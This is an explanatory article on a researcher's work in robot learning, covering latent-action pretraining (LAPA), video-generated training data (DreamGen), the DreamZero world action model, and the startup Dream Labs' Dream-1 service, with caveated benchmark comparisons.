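The team pretrained models on Bridge, which contains 60,000 recordings of a different robot arm; Open X-Embodiment, which contains the 970,000 demonstrations used to train OpenVLA; and a collection of about 220,000 videos of people handling everyday objects. For comparison, the team also built ActionVLA, which starts from the same vision-language model as LAPA but learns from real commands.

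| Model | Pretraining data | Score with partial credit (%) | Tasks completed, out of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot pretraining | none | 21.2 | 4 |
| OpenVLA | Bridge, with commands | 30.8 | 7 |
| ActionVLA | Bridge, with commands | 32.6 | 9 |
| LAPA | Bridge, video only | 36.8 | 12 |
| LAPA | human videos | 34.0 | 11 |
| OpenVLA | Open X-Embodiment, with commands | 43.9 | 15 |
| LAPA | Open X-Embodiment, video only | 50.1 | 19 |

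The best LAPA model saw no robot commands during pretraining, yet it completed more tasks than OpenVLA, though only four more. When the team compared individual attempts from the same starting positions, LAPA did better in 17, OpenVLA did better in 9, and 28 were ties. These results are encouraging but not enough to establish that LAPA is the better model. The two also started from different vision-language models. LAPA completed three more tasks than ActionVLA, which started from the same vision-language model as LAPA.

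Ye and colleagues suggest that models pretrained with real commands fitted the Bridge robot's movements too closely, which made it harder to switch to the Franka arm. Their simulations are consistent with this. When pretraining and testing used the same block-pushing environment, ActionVLA succeeded 77 percent of the time and LAPA 62 percent. In a simulation closely matched to Bridge, the figures were 63.5 and 57.3 percent. But pretraining with real commands also did much better, 64.8 to 33.6 percent, in the transfer from real block-pushing videos to the simulation. The evidence that latent actions can beat real commands therefore comes from the small test with the Franka arm.

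The evidence that LAPA outperforms other ways of using unlabelled video is stronger. VPT learns from a small labelled set to predict the real command between two frames, then uses its predictions to label the rest of the video. On block pushing, it scored 44 percent and LAPA scored 62 percent. UniPi, which generates a video of the task and works out commands from it, scored 22 percent. VPT scored higher than LAPA in one test on unfamiliar objects, 60.8 to 54.8, when it had 7,000 labelled demonstrations instead of 1,000.

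Pretraining on human videos produced the most surprising result in the table, since people and robots have such different bodies. The content of the videos seems to have mattered a great deal. LAPA was better at knocking things over after pretraining on the human videos, which included 6,655 clips of that task, than after pretraining on Bridge, which had two. It scored 23.6 percent at putting objects in the sink after pretraining on the human videos and 43.1 percent after pretraining on Bridge, most of which resembles that task.

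Pretraining the best LAPA model also took roughly 26 to 40 times less computation than pretraining OpenVLA. It took 272 hours of computing on H100 chips, while OpenVLA took 21,500 hours on older A100 chips, and an H100 is two to three times as fast. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the small number of codes and partly to their starting model, which had already learned to predict video frames.

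LAPA's main weakness was grasping. On the sink task, the best LAPA model reached the right object 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for OpenVLA, but it often closed the gripper too early and completed 5 attempts, while OpenVLA completed 9. The team thought more codes might capture finer movements. They also reported that the model was slow to respond in real time, and they had not tried the method on videos of driving or navigation.

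### Other ways to use video

Jang contributed to two more papers on the same shortage of robot data. He was fourth of 12 authors, after three joint first authors, on *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025). In HAMSTER, a large vision-language model draws a rough path for the gripper on the camera image, and a smaller model uses depth information to turn the path into movements. The large model can learn from simulations and other robots, because a path on an image does not depend on one robot's commands. In tests on a physical robot, HAMSTER's average success score was about 20 points above OpenVLA's. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a flat path cannot convey force or rotation.

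*Magma* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a single model trained to operate both computer screens and robots. Jang was tenth of 13 authors on this Microsoft-led project. Magma learns to pick out numbered marks on objects or buttons and, for video, to predict the paths the marks will follow, instead of using latent actions. A person can inspect those paths directly, but can tell little from a latent action until a decoder turns it into an image.

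GRAPE, a November 2024 paper on training robots from preferences, also connected Jang's two fields. He is fourth of its nine authors, according to dblp.

Jang gave an invited talk on the paper at OpenAI in October 2024. Latent actions soon became a research area of their own. Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues adapted the idea to different kinds of robot model in *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025). They report that their method outperformed models pretrained on real commands, both in simulation and on a physical robot. *ReLAP* (2026) counts LAPA among the early approaches. Some of the later methods it describes replace the fixed set of codes with continuous values, which capture finer motion.

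Ye and colleagues had also noticed that their decoder could serve as a simple world model, which predicts how a scene will change. They gave LAPA an image and the instruction to take broccoli out of a pot, then fed each predicted action to the decoder to produce the next image. In the resulting sequence, the arm reached into the pot and the broccoli disappeared. World models became Jang's main subject at NVIDIA, beginning with DreamGen.

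## Robot models at NVIDIA and the founding of Dream Labs (2024–2026)

In October 2024 Jang moved from NVIDIA's robotics lab to its GEAR group, which develops general-purpose AI for robots. According to his home page, he interned there for five months under Scott Reed and Jim Fan and became a research scientist in March 2025. He then led the world model team for Project GR00T, NVIDIA's programme to build general models for humanoid robots.

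The group released GR00T N1, an open VLA for humanoids, in March 2025. Jang led the team that worked on its video generation models and on latent actions, the movement codes he had used in LAPA.

Jang said his team's goal was to find a way to improve robots by adding computing power to world models, which often work by generating video. The usual alternative was to collect more human demonstrations.

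### DreamGen

NVIDIA's *DreamGen* (2025), released that May, uses a video generator to produce training data. Jang and Seonghyeon Ye head its list of authors, which also includes Jang's doctoral advisers, Zettlemoyer and Fox. The method has four steps:

1. The team fine-tunes a video generator on recordings of one robot, so that it learns how that robot's body moves.
2. They give the generator a starting image and a written instruction, and it produces a video of the robot carrying out the task. The task and the place can both be new.
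3. The video contains no robot commands, so a second model estimates them. This can be a latent action model or an inverse dynamics model, which looks at how the scene changed and works out what command would have caused the change.
4. They train the robot's controller on the generated videos and estimated commands, much as they would on human demonstrations.

The real recordings for the main experiment showed a humanoid doing one pick-and-place task in one environment. The team then trained the robot's controller on 50 generated videos for each new task. The humanoid performed 22 new behaviours and was tested in 10 new environments. NVIDIA calls this zero-shot because nobody had demonstrated the new tasks, but the controller still needed a separate batch of generated videos for each one. The count of 22 doesn't show how reliably the robot performed them.

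In simulation, the team varied the number of generated videos from none to 240,000. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of that number, so going from 1,000 videos to 10,000 would help about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. On this evidence, more computing power improves robot performance, but each further gain requires a larger increase than the last.

The team also compared four video generators. Those that followed instructions and the laws of physics more closely tended to produce better controllers. DreamGen used the generator only to train the controller, but Jang's next major project used a video generator to control the robot itself.

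### DreamZero

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., February 2026) presented DreamZero. Ye is the first author and Jang the last, and both are among the four project leads. DreamZero has 14 billion weights and is built on Wan2.1, a model that turns a still image into a video.

The team calls it a world action model, or WAM, because it predicts future video and the robot's movements together. A VLA starts from a model trained on still images, which may recognize a shoelace without having learned how one comes undone, while a video model is trained on footage of many things moving.

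The prediction combines two problems:

p(video, movements | past) = p(video | past) × p(movements | past and future video)

"Past" stands for the earlier camera images, the instruction and the robot's current joint positions. The first factor is ordinary video prediction, and the second is the inverse dynamics problem from DreamGen. DreamZero learns both in one network, which the team expected to keep the movements closely matched to the video.

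During training, a program mixes random noise into the video and the movements:

noisy value = t × real value + (1 − t) × noise

The network learns to predict the real value minus the noise. Suppose the real value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The noisy value is then −0.1, and the correct prediction is 1.2. Adding three quarters of that prediction, 0.9, to the noisy value recovers 0.8. To control a robot, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several such steps.

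Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds of movement. Once the robot has moved, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's input with real camera images. This prevents mistakes in the predicted video from building up over a long task.

The idea of predicting video and movement together predates DreamZero. Dream Labs credits DreamZero with introducing world action models, but Ye and his co-authors apply the name to several earlier systems, including some from 2024 and 2025. They chose "world" over "video" because future versions might predict touch or force. The advance they claim is how widely DreamZero generalizes.

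### The comparison with VLAs

The team collected about 500 hours of recordings by controlling the AgiBot G1, a mobile robot with two arms, in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and supermarkets. They recorded a wide range of chores rather than many repetitions of a few tasks. They then trained DreamZero and two leading VLAs on this data, π0.5 from the start-up Physical Intelligence and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. A separate comparison used a single Franka arm and the public DROID dataset.

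All the AgiBot tests used new surroundings and new objects, with 80 attempts per model on each set of tasks. The scores include partial credit.

| Test | DreamZero (%) | Best VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, 10 tasks in the training data | 62.2 | 27.4 |
| AgiBot, 10 tasks not in the training data | 39.5 | 16.3 |
| Franka, 20 tasks not in the training data | 49 | 33 |

The VLAs in the AgiBot rows had already trained on thousands of hours of recordings from other robots, an advantage DreamZero lacked. Versions of the VLAs without this training scored close to zero. The scores include partial credit, which makes all the models look more capable than they were. On the unfamiliar Franka tasks, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts, GR00T N1.6 finished 5 and π0.5 finished 3.

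DreamZero's size does not seem to explain its lead. In shorter training runs, the team enlarged a VLA to match it, and the VLA still scored zero on easy pick-and-place tasks. DreamZero scored 50 percent, and a smaller version with 5 billion weights scored 21 percent. Varied recordings also mattered, since the larger DreamZero scored only 33 percent when trained on the same number of hours of repetitive recordings.

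The lead shrank when the team trained each model for a particular task, using 12 to 40 hours of extra recordings. DreamZero was clearly better at packing fruit, but about as good as the best VLA at folding shirts and clearing tables. World action models therefore look most useful for tasks a robot has not been trained to do. NVIDIA's researchers designed and ran these comparisons, so independent tests are needed to confirm the size of the lead.

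Most of DreamZero's failures began in the video it generated. When the video showed the arm making a mistake, the robot made the same mistake. Ye and colleagues concluded that a better video generator would directly improve the robot's performance. DreamGen's comparison of generators also led to this conclusion.

### Moving to another robot

Researchers use the word "embodiment" for a particular robot body, including its arms, grippers and cameras. Recordings from one embodiment often transfer poorly to another because the same command can produce a different movement.

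The DreamZero team first tried transferring skills through video alone. They recorded people or a two-armed robot called YAM doing nine tasks that were missing from the AgiBot data, then trained the model to predict those videos without any commands. AgiBot's average score on the nine tasks rose from 38.3 percent to 54.3 percent with 12 minutes of human video, and to 55.4 percent with 20 minutes of YAM video. The standard errors were between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain. By then the team had trained the model on videos of all nine tasks, though they call the tasks unseen.

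In the second experiment, they adapted the model trained on AgiBot to control YAM, using 55 recordings of 11 tasks, about 30 minutes in all. YAM then followed instructions to pick up and place objects that did not appear in those recordings, including pumpkins, teddy bears and paper bags.

Ye and colleagues gave two reasons why so little data was enough. Both robots have two arms with simple two-fingered grippers, so they look alike on camera. The model could also already predict how the scene should change, so it had to learn only which commands would make YAM change it that way. The transfer was impressive, but the test consisted of variations on pick-and-place, so it tested the model on new objects more than on new kinds of movement.

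### Making it fast enough

The first version took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut the planning time to about 0.15 seconds, or roughly seven decisions a second. The robot carries out one plan while the model prepares the next, so it does not have to wait.

The team sped up the model by splitting the calculations between two processors, storing some numbers at lower precision and rewriting slow parts of the software. They also reused earlier calculations when successive noise-removal steps pointed in nearly the same direction, which cut the number of full steps from 16 to 4.

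A variant called DreamZero-Flash needs only one step. Its training pairs very noisy video with movements that have varying amounts of noise, so it learns to produce precise movements before the generated video is clear. On a table-clearing task, the normal model scored 83 percent with four steps and 52 percent with one, while Flash scored 74 percent with one.

According to the paper's introduction, the full 38-fold speed-up causes no loss of performance, but the table-clearing scores do not establish that. The nine-point drop could be due to chance, given standard errors of 6 and 10 points, but a test this small could also miss a real loss.

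Even at this speed, DreamZero needed two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors, while some VLAs made more than 20 decisions a second on consumer hardware. Its memory held only about six seconds of video, so a long job would need a separate planner or a much longer memory. Ye and colleagues expected it to perform poorly on tasks that require accuracy to within less than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

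The team released the model's weights, and outside developers have begun to adapt them. One is the start-up Robocurve, which builds tests of AI models on real robots, according to the accelerator Y Combinator. Robocurve trained DreamZero on 5,145 further YAM recordings of jobs such as packing boxes and plugging in cables to make *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*. It trained only a small set of added weights, a shortcut that the DreamZero team had found to work less well. Robocurve chose which version to release by its results on recordings held back from training, a weaker test than having a robot attempt the tasks.

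NVIDIA's GR00T 2, from November 2026, is also a world action model. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* lists adapting to a new robot with 30 minutes of data as one of the benefits of these models.

### Founding Dream Labs

Jang left NVIDIA and founded Dream Labs around April 2026 with Scott Reed, You Liang Tan and Yunhao Ge. All three had worked on DreamZero, and Reed had been one of Jang's mentors at GEAR. The founders trace the company to the YAM experiment. They had expected a new robot to need hundreds or thousands of hours of its own data, but 30 minutes was enough for useful results.

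Dream Labs' business plan starts from a circular problem. People will not buy a robot until it is useful, but developers need data from that robot to make it useful, and they can collect the data only once people own it. Carmakers avoided this problem because people drove their cars anyway, which produced data. The company hopes that a general model can make a new robot useful from the first day, so that its owners start producing data too.

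The company also expects cheap hardware to help. It points to a two-armed setup for $2,000 and seven two-armed wheeled robots for under $15,000 each. As evidence of demand, it cites Microduck, a $399 walking robot from Hugging Face that sold more than 10,000 units in four days. But people bought Microduck because it is charming, so its sales are weak evidence of whether they would pay for a robot that does chores imperfectly.

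The investment firm B Capital led the seed round that Dream Labs announced at its launch on October 19, according to Bipsiq's *Dream Labs Raises $90 Million in Seed Funding Led by B Capital* (2026).

### How Dream-1 works

Dream-1 is a world action model that customers use over the internet. Their software sends Dream Labs a written instruction and images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, and receives movements for the robot to carry out.

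The model specifies where each gripper should go and whether it should open or close, rather than issuing commands for every joint, as a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai explains (吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*). Two robots with different arms can therefore receive the same instruction, such as "move the left gripper ten centimetres forward", and each calculate its own joint angles.

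Dream-1 does not plan the path of the whole arm, so it can fail when an obstacle is in the way, a joint reaches its limit or an arm's geometry is very unusual. It works with two-armed robots that have two-fingered grippers, but it does not handle walking, driving, hands with many fingers or control of the whole body.

Dream Labs shows the model controlling 27 unfamiliar robots in simulation and a range of real ones, including the PR2, a research robot released 18 years earlier. Testers at 12 outside sites, including KAIST and Robocurve, also tried it on tasks such as folding a box, stacking cups and lifting a test tube from a rack. The company labels its simulation clips as picked examples, so they show what Dream-1 can do on a good attempt but not how often it succeeds. Dream Labs describes the result as "early signs" of generalization to new robots.

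The available scores are less impressive than the videos. 吕 reports that Dream-1 averaged 59 percent per task in results that Dream Labs published. *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that it did better on simple pick-and-place tasks, with a success rate of 80 percent. At that rate, the robot would finish a job requiring ten such actions in a row about one time in nine, assuming each action succeeds or fails independently.

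For customers who need more, Dream Labs offers to fine-tune the model on a small number of demonstrations, a process it says takes hours. Fine-tuning makes the product more practical but requires some of the data collection that the company set out to avoid.

Dream Labs advertises Dream-1 from $3 an hour, while Koetsier writes that it costs as little as 75 cents. He does not explain the lower figure, and the company's own price is safer to use.

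Dream Labs also described its service as the first publicly available API (an interface that lets other software use the model) for a general robot model. Physical Intelligence had opened a beta of its own API six days earlier, on October 13, so the claim is true only if that beta does not count as publicly available.

### Generalization and reliability

Jang has called generalization "the only direction that lasts" in robotics. His work since LAPA fits that view, because each project aimed to reduce the data needed for a new task or machine.

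A factory manager may care more about whether a robot can do one job all day. As 吕 points out, a benchmark score doesn't measure how often a robot succeeds in a real factory or home, or show that it can work for long periods without supervision. Safety, response time and running costs also matter. Jang could be right about where research should go, and Dream Labs could still lack a product reliable enough for many buyers.

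General-purpose AI models have become serious competitors to systems designed specifically for robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating*, published on November 23, 2026, ranks robot controllers across many benchmarks, and language models held the first two places. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best controller completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months.

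Results from physical robots support the same conclusion. XDOF, a robotics company and one of Dream-1's outside testers, runs a benchmark of 16 two-armed tasks with 30 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

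These results support Jang's emphasis on generalization but weaken the case that a robot needs a model built around video prediction to generalize. Dream Labs may have a stronger argument on cost. By its own figures, an attempt with Dream-1 costs about a sixteenth as much as one with Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
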